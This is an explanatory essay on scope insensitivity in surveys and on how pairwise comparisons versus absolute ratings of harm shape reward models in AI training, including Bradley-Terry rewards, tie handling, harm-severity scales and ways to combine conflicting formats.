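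In laboratory and field experiments, changing which options people could see strongly affected how sensitive they were to scope. The results suggest that the effects of question order can disappear when people know about every valuation task before they answer the first question. This favours the view that comparison informs people, and it means that some apparent inconsistency comes from introducing unexpected tasks partway through a survey.

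Payne's study of five environmental programmes suggests the opposite, because people knew that five questions were coming and still offered much more for whichever programme came first. The two findings may be compatible, since someone who knows only how many programmes there will be cannot yet compare them.

Early notice does not remove the pressure to be consistent, though, because a person who knows that she will have to value both 2,000 and 200,000 birds can plan two answers that look sensible together. A better test would be to describe both numbers to everyone, tell each person that she will value only one, and compare those who valued the smaller number with those who valued the larger. Everyone would know the same facts, and nobody would have a second answer to make consistent with the first.

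### People who ignore the number

An average can also look flat because some respondents ignored the amount, which economists call attribute non-attendance. If a share s of people ignore the amount and everyone else gives it a weight of a, a model that treats them all alike will estimate an average weight of about (1 − s) × a. If 60 per cent ignore it, the estimate will be only about 40 per cent of the weight the others give it, and a modest sample may not detect an effect that small.

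Giguere, Moore and Whitehead (2018), in *Valuing Hemlock Woolly Adelgid Control in Public Forests*, looked for this among 907 residents of North Carolina, who considered programmes to protect hemlock trees from an invasive insect. Each person answered a series of yes-or-no questions, and for some people the programme's features could change between questions. Everyone's first question had the same form, so the survey provided an external test from the first answers and an internal test from the later ones. When the researchers took account of which features people said they had ignored, the effects of ecologically and socially important forest became positive and statistically significant.

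When people ignore the price in a survey, a good looks more valuable than it is to them, whereas ignoring the number of trees makes the extra trees look less valuable. In his review, Whitehead describes his own survey about a seabird sanctuary, in which he estimated a 36 per cent probability that people ignored the price. Correcting for this halved the amount they appeared willing to pay.

The correction is harder to interpret as evidence about preferences. Someone may ignore the number because she is in a hurry, because she cannot tell whether it is large, or because she does not care about it. The survey has missed a concern she already had only in the first two cases. A defender of flat answers could say that the hemlock model shows sensitivity because it sets aside people who gave flat answers sincerely. It would help to ask people why they ignored the number and to check whether they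 still ignore it after learning what a typical number is.

### An experiment with four groups

A single experiment could test most of these explanations together. Everyone would rate, from 0 to 100, how bad it is that a chemical leak has made people ill. Ratings are more suitable than offers of money, because a limited budget does not affect them. The groups would differ as follows:

- **Alone:** each person rates one leak, which affects either 50 people or 5,000.
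- **Range:** each person rates one leak, but also learns how many people such leaks typically affect, and the smallest and largest numbers on record.
- **Side by side:** each person sees both leaks and rates them on the same page.
- **Hidden:** each person reads about both leaks and rates one. Her answer then disappears, and after some unrelated questions she sees both descriptions again and rates the other leak.

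The outcome to measure is D, the average rating of the larger leak minus the average rating of the smaller one. The main views lead to different predictions for D.

| View | Alone | Range | Side by side | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People care about the number but cannot judge it without background information | Low | High | High | High |
| People picture a typical victim until a comparison draws their attention to the number | Low | Low | High | High |
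| Comparison exaggerates a difference that matters little to people | Low | Low | High | High |
| People match their later answer to their earlier one | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Flat answers are accurate because extra victims add little | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| People build a preference as they answer | Low | Depends on the range | High | Depends on what they remember |

The table omits the view that the right format depends on the purpose, because that view is about how to use the answers and implies no prediction about what they will be.

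The most direct measure of pressure to be consistent is the difference between the side-by-side and hidden groups:

D(side by side) − D(alone) = [D(hidden) − D(alone)] + [D(side by side) − D(hidden)]

Suppose that D is 5 in the alone group, 45 in the side-by-side group and 35 in the hidden group. Seeing both leaks together then adds 40 points to D, and 30 of those remain when people can no longer see their first answer. Consistency probably accounts for at least the other 10, because some people in the hidden group will remember roughly what they wrote. To check this, a researcher can have half of the hidden group rate the larger leak first and the other half rate the smaller one first, then compare the two halves' first answers. At that point everyone has read about both leaks, but no one has an earlier answer to remember.

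Some of the rows would still be hard to tell apart. Someone who overlooks the number until she sees a comparison should give the same pattern of answers as someone who exaggerates its importance because of the comparison. Adding an irrelevant difference, such as the serial numbers of the chemical tanks, would help to separate them.

People in the range group may take the range as a hint that the number matters, unless they also learn typical values for other details of the leak. A range can also make ratings sensitive to the number mechanically, if people place the smallest number on record at 0 and the largest at 100. Giving some people an accurate range for local leaks and others an accurate range for leaks worldwide would show how far the ratings follow the range.

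Existing studies cover these cells very unevenly. External scope tests, including the bird survey, provide plenty of evidence on harms that people judge in isolation. Internal tests, choice experiments and the studies of driverless cars provide plenty on harms and goods that people judge side by side. Foster and Mourato covered both cells for the same public goods, but their two methods also required different kinds of answer.

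The best evidence on the effect of telling people the range is Hsee's experiment with exam scores, in which ratings spread out sharply once students knew the best and worst scores. This supports the view that information alone can make people sensitive to a number, but the experiment did not test judgements about harm.

There is almost no evidence on how people value both the part and the whole when they cannot see their first answer. The closest is a study by Heberlein and colleagues, which interviewed people twice, two weeks apart. For stopping spear fishing, only about one in five offered more for the whole than for the part. But 46 per cent offered nothing in either interview and so could not show sensitivity. Among those who offered something at least once, the share was about 37 per cent. This is lower than one would expect if people felt strong pressure to be consistent with an answer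 from two weeks before. The study does not show how much seeing the first answer would have raised that share, because no group valued the part and the whole together.

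## Pairwise comparison and absolute rating of harm in AI training data

AI developers already ask annotators to judge single responses and pairs of responses, but usually on overall quality rather than the size of a harm. How much an annotator's view about the size of a harm affects the finished system depends partly on how the developer turns her answers into a reward.

### From an answer to a reward

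With ratings, the developer trains the reward model to reproduce the score. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and trained a model to keep this error small:

(σ(f) − a)²

Here a is the rescaled score, f is the model's output for the response, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose an annotator gives 2 out of 7 both to a response that would harm 50 people and to one that would harm 5,000. Both scores become 1/6, so the model learns to give both responses an f of about −1.6.

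With comparisons, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

When two responses have equal rewards, the probability that a person prefers either one is 50 per cent. With a difference of 1, the probability that they prefer the response with the higher reward is 73 per cent, and with a difference of 2.2 it is 90 per cent. The developer chooses rewards that make people's actual choices most probable by minimising −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

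*From Approximation to Emergence* warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value, since only differences between scores matter. The two responses in a pair normally answer the same request, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to that request would not change any predicted choice. Suppose one user wants help hiding a leak that will make 50 people ill, and another wants help hiding one that will make 5,000 ill. Annotators see a refusal and a helpful answer to each request, and prefer the refusal both times. They see only one number of victims at a time, so this is separate evaluation of the number, even though they are comparing responses. A pairwise format makes people compare the sizes of two harms only if the two responses differ in how many people they would harm.

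Ties cause another problem. Bansal and colleagues drop every pair that annotators call equal, because the formula above cannot use ties. Suppose 100 annotators compare a response that would harm 50 people with one that would harm 5,000. Eighty call them equally bad, 18 say the larger harm is worse, and 2 say the smaller one is. After the developer drops the ties, 90 per cent of the remaining answers favour the smaller harm, and the reward model learns a difference of 2.2. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side would give a split of 58 to 42 and a difference of only 0.3. Dropping ties can therefore make a largely insensitive group of annotators look very sensitive.

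Some comparison data began as ratings. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on rankings, and a simple way to produce one is to pair the highest-rated response to a request with a random lower-rated one. If annotators scored each response alone, the pairs record separate judgements, whatever formula the developer later applies to them.

### How often the two formats disagree

Bansal and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge 500 pairs of responses from a small language model, Alpaca-7B. Some workers rated the responses one at a time and others picked the better of two or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether the response with the higher rating was also the one that people picked. The introduction to their paper says that the formats disagreed in 58 per cent of human comparisons, but their detailed results give 59.4 per cent for people and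 58 per cent for GPT-3.5, the AI system that they also used as an annotator. These are the results for people, as shares of all pairs:

| | Compared: equal | Compared: first better | Compared: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Rated first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Rated second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement comes from ties. In 45.0 per cent of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2 per cent. When both produced a winner, it was the same response about two thirds of the time, compared with half expected by chance.

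The raters and the comparers were also different people, 13 in each group, so some of the disagreement has nothing to do with format. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one annotator's comparison matched the majority of three others who did the same task. Counting half a point when only one side called a pair equal, agreement was 62.7 per cent. The same rule applied to the table above gives:

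40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1 per cent

By this measure, people who used different formats agreed about as well as people who used the same one. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because each label in the table combines three annotators' answers and so should be steadier than one person's. Still, the paper's claim that ratings and rankings disagree 60 per cent of the time makes the disagreement sound much worse than it is.

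A smaller test in an appendix is more relevant to the dispute about scope. Annotators saw both responses together and scored each from 1 to 7, the same scale as in the separate ratings, so only the evaluation mode differed. These side-by-side ratings disagreed with the separate ones in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons, nearly as often as the choices did. If the disagreement had come mainly from asking for a choice instead of a score, keeping the score should have removed much of it. Like Hsee's experiment with the programmers, the result therefore suggests that the cause is joint evaluation rather than the response scale.

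The evidence would be stronger if Bansal and colleagues had also collected the separate ratings twice. They don't report how often two such sets would disagree. If that figure were also close to 58 per cent, seeing the responses together would explain very little of the disagreement between separate and side-by-side ratings. They also don't say who provided the side-by-side ratings.

The format affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with those of a rival system, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated responses one at a time, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. A developer who both trains and tests with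 comparisons will probably see good results, but they may be due partly to the matching format.

### The same people in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed one weakness of this design by having the same people work in both formats. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate course and took 720 pairs of responses from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, half of them from its harmlessness section. Each annotator rated responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same responses in pairs, saying which was better, if either, and by how much.

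| | Same answer | Same answer, or a tie on at least one side | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |
| Two people, both comparing | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
| One person, once in each format | 60% | 88% | 0.50 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. People reversed their own preference in about 12 per cent of pairs, close to the 14 per cent that Bansal and colleagues found between groups.

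Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that pairwise comparison and absolute rating may measure different things, because annotators agreed less with themselves across formats than with each other within one format. In the full data, they agreed more with themselves. The reported result appears only after Dsouza and Kovatchev remove the items on which two annotators strongly disagreed, which is bound to raise agreement between annotators.

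Dsouza and Kovatchev's study had no group that did the same task twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how AI systems use what they remember about a person, offers a rough substitute. Its participants repeated 75 comparisons in a second session and preferred the same response 68.0 per cent of the time. The rate was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6 per cent when they had called it slightly better. If annotators generally change their answers this often, ordinary inconsistency could account for most of the apparent effect of format in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study.

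Dsouza and Kovatchev also found no sign that comparisons are easier or more reliable than ratings, though people often prefer comparisons for those reasons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) did find a modest advantage for comparisons when experts judged aesthetic quality. Individual experts' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items and 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated them. But experts choosing the better of two pictures may have an easier task than annotators weighing a rude answer against a misleading one.

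None of these studies varies the number of victims while holding everything else fixed. Two responses can differ in accuracy, length and tone at once, so judgements could differ little between formats overall even if the format had a large effect on how much weight raters give to a death toll.

### Order without size

Suppose that annotators do see pairs of responses that differ only in how many people they would harm. Whenever one harm is ten times as large as the other, they call the larger one worse 90 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then needs the reward to fall by the same amount for every factor of ten:

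ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

If harm to one person has a reward of 0, the rewards are:

| People harmed | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | −2.2 | −4.4 | −6.6 | −8.8 | −11.0 |

The reward model puts the harms in the right order. But further training usually pushes an AI system towards the highest average reward, so the system also needs the right sizes. Consider an action with an even chance of harming 10 people or 100,000. Its average reward is:

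0.5 × (−2.2) + 0.5 × (−11.0) = −6.6

This is also the reward for harming 1,000 people for certain, although the gamble harms 50,005 people on average. If each victim counts equally, the gamble is about 50 times as bad.

More careful annotators would not correct this. If they picked the larger harm 99 per cent of the time, the reward would fall by 4.6 for every factor of ten instead of 2.2, but the gamble would still be exactly as bad as 1,000 certain victims. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a difference from how often people disagree about it, so the steps in reward will be equal whenever people are equally consistent at every tenfold step. If everyone always picks the larger harm, the choices set no upper limit on the difference in reward.

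The same choices also fit a completely different view of size. Define the badness of a harm as h = e^(−r). The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes:

P(A called worse than B) = h_A / (h_A + h_B)

With the rewards above, h grows ninefold whenever the number of victims grows tenfold, which is a scope elasticity of about 0.95. A system that minimised average h would treat the gamble as about 40 times as bad as 1,000 certain victims. Since r and h predict every choice equally well, the annotators have given no reason to average r instead of h. Asking them to compare the gamble itself with 1,000 certain victims would provide some of the missing information.

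Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that a training method that learns only which of two responses people prefer will, for some preferences, fail to select the best available model. In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, while another improves the spelling and style of two other answers. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, even though the medical correction might be worth 100 and each improvement in style only 0.2.

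How often people choose one response over another does not necessarily show how much worse the other is, because almost everyone will prefer the version without a spelling mistake and the version with correct medical advice. The Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so the developer has to infer the frequency from similar cases.

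Whitfill and Slocum address this by asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five people, who took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than if they had only chosen the better response. They then trained a model so that the difference in reward between two responses matched the amount annotators would pay. On new pairs, its predictions of what people would pay had 56 per cent less squared error than those of a model trained only on choices.

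The sums contain information that the choices lack, but they may not reflect the size of a harm accurately. Annotators are answering a version of the question put to the shoppers in Atlanta. An annotator sees two responses together but prices only one pair at a time. She might offer $5 to avoid advice that would harm 50 people and, an hour later, $5 to avoid advice that would harm 5,000. Whitfill and Slocum cite hundreds of studies in support of asking what people would pay, but economists have argued since the bird survey about whether such sums follow the size of a harm. Training on the sums would build any insensitivity to size into the reward.

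### Scales with a top

A rating scale with a maximum score can represent only a limited range of harm sizes, even though ratings seem to measure size directly. Suppose that harm to 100,000 people gets the highest score on a scale from 0 to 100. An annotator rating in proportion to the number of victims would have to give 1,000 victims a 1 and 10 victims a 0.01. If the form accepts only whole numbers, every harm to fewer than 500 people rounds to 0.

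She will probably want to distinguish a harm to 10 people from a harm to 400, so she may add 20 points for each factor of ten instead. Then 10 victims score 20, 1,000 score 60 and 100,000 score 100. The average of 20 and 100 is 60, so a system that minimised the average score would again rank 1,000 certain victims and the gamble equally. A million victims would also score 100, because the scale ends there.

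People also use rating scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some experts gave the lowest or highest score on a five-point scale to only 10 per cent of items, and others to as many as 81 per cent. If two people mean different things by a 5, averaging their scores will not show how much worse one harm is than another.

Language models have a similar problem. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked several open models to score political texts from 1 to 9 for qualities such as negativity. The scores bunched around a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Asking the models to compare texts in pairs produced better measurements.

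But the researchers did as well or better without any comparison, by using the probability that the model assigned to each possible score. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a score of 8 and 0.3 to a score of 9, it will normally answer 8, but its average is:

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 = 8.3

So a model can register a difference between two texts and still give them the same score. Some apparent insensitivity in AI ratings of harm might disappear in the same way, although Licht and colleagues did not test judgements of harm. They also measured accuracy against scores they had derived from people's comparisons of paired texts, using the Bradley-Terry model. Someone who distrusts comparisons would not accept those scores as the standard.

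### How datasets grade harm

Recent projects that grade harm mostly use short rating scales. Examples are *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which gathered more than 82,000 human ratings of AI responses; *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), on AI-generated images; *DisaBench* (2026), on harms to disabled people; and *MME-Safety* (2026), which tests models that take both text and images. *HarmProfile* (2026) is an exception because it compares responses in pairs, but a language model makes the comparisons.

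| | Who judges | Format | Where the number of victims could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* | People | Rating from 1 to 5 | Top level: severe harm that may be irreversible or highly damaging |
| *Whose View of Safety?* | People | Rating from 0 to 4 | Annotators judge how harmful or offensive an image is to them and to others |
| *DisaBench* | People | Rating from 1 to 5, and three ratings of severity | A separate label for whether a request concerns an individual or a group |
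| *MME-Safety* | GPT-4o | Rating from 0 to 10 | Scores of 7 to 10 cover all lethal or catastrophic consequences |
| *HarmProfile* | GPT-4o-mini | Choice between two responses, or a tie | The more harmful response is the one with more usable dangerous information |

None of these scales does much to account for the number of people harmed. In *MME-Safety*, a single death already belongs in the top band, so it can score at most three points less than a hundred thousand deaths. *DisaBench* comes closest to recording the number separately, but its label does not distinguish a group of five people from a group of five million. The comparison in *HarmProfile* would not solve this problem, because one response can contain more usable information than another and still threaten fewer people.

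A longer scale is not enough either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found inconsistent scores even on the 0-to-100 scale of PluriHarms.

There seems to be no published experiment in which annotators judge harms to different numbers of people both one at a time and side by side, although older work on toxicity or severity may contain one. The claim that pairwise comparison would make annotators more sensitive to the number of victims therefore rests on experiments with dinnerware, baseball cards and household goods, and on surveys about public goods. It is a reasonable guess but not an established finding about annotation.

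### Training annotators to fit the formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's answers to fit a formula, whereas developers usually choose a formula and hope that the answers fit it. Participants watched a vehicle take two different paths across a grid and said which path they preferred. They had all learned that each move lost a point, a coin earned one, and reaching the goal earned 50.

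A common formula assumes that people prefer the path that collected more points. Another assumes that they prefer the path with less regret, meaning its decisions were closer to the best possible ones. The two can conflict, for example when a vehicle picks up a few coins while heading away from the goal.

The researchers taught one formula to ten participants and the other to another ten, and left ten more untrained. Each participant judged 50 pairs of paths. Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended formula significantly better. The training carried over less well to an unfamiliar game. People who had learned to count points still did so, but the choices of people who had learned the regret formula fitted it no better than those of untrained participants. The researchers suspect that the regret group was tired from learning the harder formula and then a new game.

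A better fit did not always produce a better reward model. Choices from people trained on regret led to near-perfect play more often than the untrained group's choices did, but choices from people trained to count points led to comparatively poor play.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. In a game with known points, they can check whether the reward model recovers the right values. A developer has no known values for 50 and 5,000 illnesses to check against. If she trained annotators to rate harm in proportion to the number of victims, they might learn to do it very consistently, and the reward model might fit their ratings almost perfectly. But she would have chosen the elasticity of 1, and the ratings would show only how well the annotators had learned it. Teaching them how many people such leaks usually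 affect would be less intrusive, because they could still decide for themselves how much that number matters.

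## Keeping the disagreement between formats as uncertainty

A developer who doesn't want to decide for annotators how much the size of a harm should matter could keep their judgements from both formats. She would still need a rule for acting when the judgements conflict. She could treat them as distorted measurements of one underlying value, give each format a probability of being the right guide, or rank only the harms that both formats rank the same way.

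An invented example shows how these rules differ. Harm A is a factory fire that badly burns 20 people, and harm B is contaminated water that makes 20,000 people sick for a week. Annotators score each harm from 0 to 100, with higher scores for worse harms.

| | Harm A (fire) | Harm B (water) |
|---|---|---|
| One harm in view | 80 | 55 |
| Both harms in view | 40 | 90 |

### One hidden value behind both formats

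Payne's description of an answer as a mixture can be applied to a single score:

score = v + d + e

Here v is how bad the annotator really thinks the harm is, d is the distortion the format adds, and e is random error, which averages out over many answers.

It makes sense to model each format's error separately, because a difference in error alone can make two formats seem to disagree. Suppose everyone values a good at $50, and the chance of someone agreeing to pay $70 for it is σ((50 − 70)/s), where σ is the logistic function and s is the amount of error in the format. About 12 per cent of people will agree in a format where s is 10, and about 38 per cent will in one where s is 40. A researcher who assumed that both formats had the same error would wrongly conclude that people valued the good more in the second.

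In *Alternative non-market value-elicitation methods*, Cameron and colleagues (2002) had seven separate samples of people value the same good, one through an actual purchase and the others through six common kinds of hypothetical question. When they analysed each sample separately, the estimated values differed about as much as in earlier studies. They then fitted one model to all seven samples, in which they assumed the same underlying preferences but let the amount of error differ by format. The amount of error varied substantially, and the data did not reject common preferences for at least four of the seven formats, and possibly five.

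Some disagreement between formats is therefore probably noise. But the samples all valued the same good, so the study is a weak test of whether formats agree on how value rises with size. The formats that agreed might also share a distortion.

Different combinations of hidden values and distortions fit the same answers, as with an annotator's elasticity, and more data cannot solve this problem. Averaging over enough annotators removes the error from the example and leaves four scores, but the model has six unknowns, because each of the two harms has a hidden value and each of the four scores has its own distortion. A third format wouldn't help, because each new score would add its own distortion.

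The developer has to assume something about the distortions, and her assumption determines the result:

| Assumption | Hidden value of A | Hidden value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing one harm causes no distortion | 80 | 55 |
| Seeing both harms causes no distortion | 40 | 90 |
| The two distortions cancel out | 60 | 72.5 |

The last assumption gives different results depending on which formats the developer counts. Suppose she adds a second one-at-a-time rating, worded slightly differently, that produces the same scores as the first. If the distortions cancel out across all three formats, both harms have a hidden value of about 67. If she adds a third such rating and the distortions cancel out across all four formats, the fire comes out worse, at 70 compared with about 64 for the other harm. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) warn against simply counting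 the conditions under which people choose one thing over another, because anyone can invent further variations.

Knowing what causes the distortions would help, but Vossler and Zawojska wrote in *Toward a better understanding of elicitation effects in stated preference studies* (2018) that the causes of format effects were still poorly understood. The leading explanations are psychological cues in the question and differences in the incentives people think they have. Vossler and Zawojska point out in *Behavioral Drivers or Economic Incentives?* (2020) that earlier research on the cues had not precisely controlled the incentives.

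An experimenter can also give people a known value, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did with points in a game, and see which format's answers match it. That would measure how much a format distorts judgements about points. To use that measurement to correct scores for burns and illnesses, the developer would have to assume that the format distorts judgements about victims by the same amount.

### A probability for each format

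Instead of estimating a hidden value, the developer could ask how likely each format is to be the right guide. Let p be the probability that the right guide is the comparison, and 1 − p the probability that it is the separate rating. The expected harms are:

A: 80(1 − p) + 40p = 80 − 40p

B: 55(1 − p) + 90p = 55 + 35p

B counts as worse when 55 + 35p is greater than 80 − 40p, that is, when p is above 1/3. The developer doesn't need to know p exactly. She can treat the contaminated water as worse if she is sure comparison has at least an even chance of being the right guide.

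However, this calculation assumes that a point means the same in both formats. Suppose annotators had made the comparison on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and rated the harms 400 and 900. Their view of the harms would be the same, but the expected harms would be 80 + 320p and 55 + 845p. B would count as worse whenever p was above 25/525, or about 0.05, so a developer who was 90 per cent sure that the separate ratings were right would still have to go by the comparison.

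Dividing the larger scores by ten gives the two scales the same end points but does not give them the same unit. An annotator who sees both harms may spread her scores out just to show which is worse, and ten points then mean less in the comparison than in a separate rating. If the comparison scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, their unit depends on how consistently people choose, which has no obvious relation to points on a rating scale.

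The developer could instead rescale each format so that its highest and lowest scores are 1 apart. With only these two harms, the gap between A and B is then 1 in both formats, and B counts as worse when p is above 1/2. If a minor harm is added that scores 5 by itself and 30 in the comparison, the gap between A and B becomes 25/75 in the separate ratings and 50/60 in the comparison. The threshold falls to 2/7, or about 0.29, even though nothing about the fire or the water has changed. A common unit therefore needs its own justification, such as evidence that annotators treat a ten-point difference as equally important in both formats.

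Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face the same problem with moral theories, and they often recommend the action with the highest expected score. Each theory scores the actions, and the scores are weighted by credence, or degree of confidence, in each theory. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine a small firefighting robot in a hospital under military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many people may need later.

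| | Credence | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Duty-based theory | 0.4 | 0 | 3 |
| Expected score | | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The robot saves the patient even though it has more confidence in the theory that favours the insulin. If the duty-based theory gave the patient a score of 1 instead of 3, the robot would save the insulin. Szabo and Modgil set aside the question of where such numbers come from.

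Their own proposal lets the credences vary with the circumstances and the action. The robot has little time to predict whether the blockade will last, so one version of their method cuts the robot's credence in utilitarianism from 0.6 to 0.2 when it scores saving the insulin. The expected score for that action drops to 0.2. This doesn't change what the robot does, but it would if both theories gave their favoured action a score of 1.

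A developer might want to do the same with formats, for instance by trusting comparison more for harms whose numbers are hard to judge in isolation. But Szabo and Modgil prove that when credences vary by action, the method can pick one action even though every theory ranks the other higher. They see this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They don't think it is necessarily a flaw.

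With formats, it looks more like a flaw. Suppose that harm C scores 60 by itself and 90 in a comparison, while harm D scores 50 and 80. Both formats put C ten points above D. If the developer gives comparison a probability of 0.2 for C and 0.9 for D, the expected harms are:

C: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66

D: 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 80 = 77

D comes out worse only because all the comparison scores are 30 points higher. Subtracting 30 from each would preserve their order and the gaps between them, but C would then be worse, by 60 to 50. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't affect the ranking if each format has a single probability for all harms. A developer who varies the probabilities from harm to harm has to justify a common zero as well as a common unit.

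### Reward models that predict a range

A reward model can also represent disagreement directly. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when a reward model's data leaves out something that affects people's judgements. This missing information, which they call hidden context, could be who the annotator was, what made her judgement irrational, or which criterion she was using. The question's format is also hidden context if a developer pools ratings and comparisons without recording which is which.

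They prove that standard training on comparisons ranks each response by its Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses. This ignores how much anyone prefers it. In their example, a chatbot helps students with college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for poor students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 point each when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20 per cent gain 10 (the point values are invented). Mentioning it is better on average:

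0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2

But the answer without the grant wins 80 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. Fitting a model directly to the point values by least squares would have recovered the average.

Borda count avoids the unit problem because it uses only the order of the responses, so multiplying one scale by ten makes no difference. But it also ignores how large a gap each format finds between the harms. If half of the choices in a dataset follow the separate ratings of the fire and the water, and the other half follow the comparison, the two harms tie even when one format finds a huge gap and the other a tiny one.

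Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that the reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each response, instead of a single number. They tested this on data from Anthropic, in which some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The model detected where the two aims conflicted. They then made the model risk-averse by penalising responses with a wide spread of possible scores. This made it much less likely to prefer responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI system to do something it should refuse.

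In the example, such a model could record that A might score 80 or 40 and B might score 55 or 90. A cautious system that goes by the highest score would treat B as worse, by 90 to 80. But this method also needs the two formats to share a common unit. If the comparison scores of 40 and 90 were halved, the highest scores would be 80 for A and 55 for B, and the system would treat A as worse. A distribution also doesn't show why the scores differ. If one format causes people to make mistakes, the system should discount its scores rather than hedge between them and the correct ones.

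Other methods measure only the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, estimate this uncertainty and use it to choose which pairs of responses people compare next. This is a good way to reduce the annotation needed, but every question is a comparison, so the method cannot reveal a conflict with ratings. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 and 10,000 people answer in each format. Each average then has a standard error of only 0.2 points, but the two averages for the fire are still 40 points apart.

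### Ranking only what every format ranks alike

Bernheim and Rangel offer a way to use conflicting choices without probabilities or a common unit. They describe each choice by the available options and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect what people choose but that a planner acting for them should not treat as part of the options. A typical example is how the options are presented. One option is unambiguously better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available.

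Suppose a student in Ariely and colleagues' experiments with unpleasant noises would ask for either $3.55 or $5.76 to listen to a noise, depending on which arbitrary number she had just seen. Listening for $7 is unambiguously better for her than not listening, and listening for $3 is unambiguously worse. At $4.50 her choice depends on the number she saw, so the ordering does not rank the two options.

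This rule never overrules a choice that someone makes under conditions the planner accepts as relevant. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property ranks either the same pairs of options or fewer, and that this rule's ordering never runs in a circle. The rule comes close to the ordinary economic measure of welfare when people's inconsistencies are small, but it may rank very few pairs when they are large.

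Applied to harms, the rule ranks one as worse than another only if every format does. It does not rank the fire (A) against the water (B), whatever the developer multiplies the scores by. Leaving them unranked does not mean that they are equally bad. Imagine a slightly larger fire, A+, that scores 82 by itself and 42 in the comparison. It ranks as worse than A in both formats, but the rule does not rank it against B either. If unranked harms were equally bad, A and A+ would both be exactly as bad as B, and A+ could not be worse than A.

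The difference matters to a system that makes several decisions in a row. If it treats the lack of an agreed ranking as permission to swap one harm for another, it may replace A with B, and later B with A+. It would end up with a fire that ranks as worse than the original in both formats. To avoid this, it has to remember which harm it started with.

In disputes about scope, annotators usually rate the smaller and larger harms equally in one format, rather than reversing their order. Suppose that harms to 50 and to 5,000 people both score 80 when annotators see only one of them, but score 60 and 90 when they see both. The strict ordering doesn't rank these harms, because annotators don't rate the larger one worse when they see each separately. Bernheim and Rangel also define a weaker ordering, which ranks the larger harm as worse if annotators rate it worse in at least one format and better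 in none. They prefer the strict ordering, partly because the weaker one can produce cycles, where A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Such cycles can't occur if every format gives each harm a fixed score, so a developer with scores like these could use the weaker ordering.

The weaker ordering uses comparison to rank harms whenever separate ratings are flat. People who think flat ratings are errors would welcome this, but someone who thinks they are accurate would object that a tie is also a judgement and the rule ignores it.

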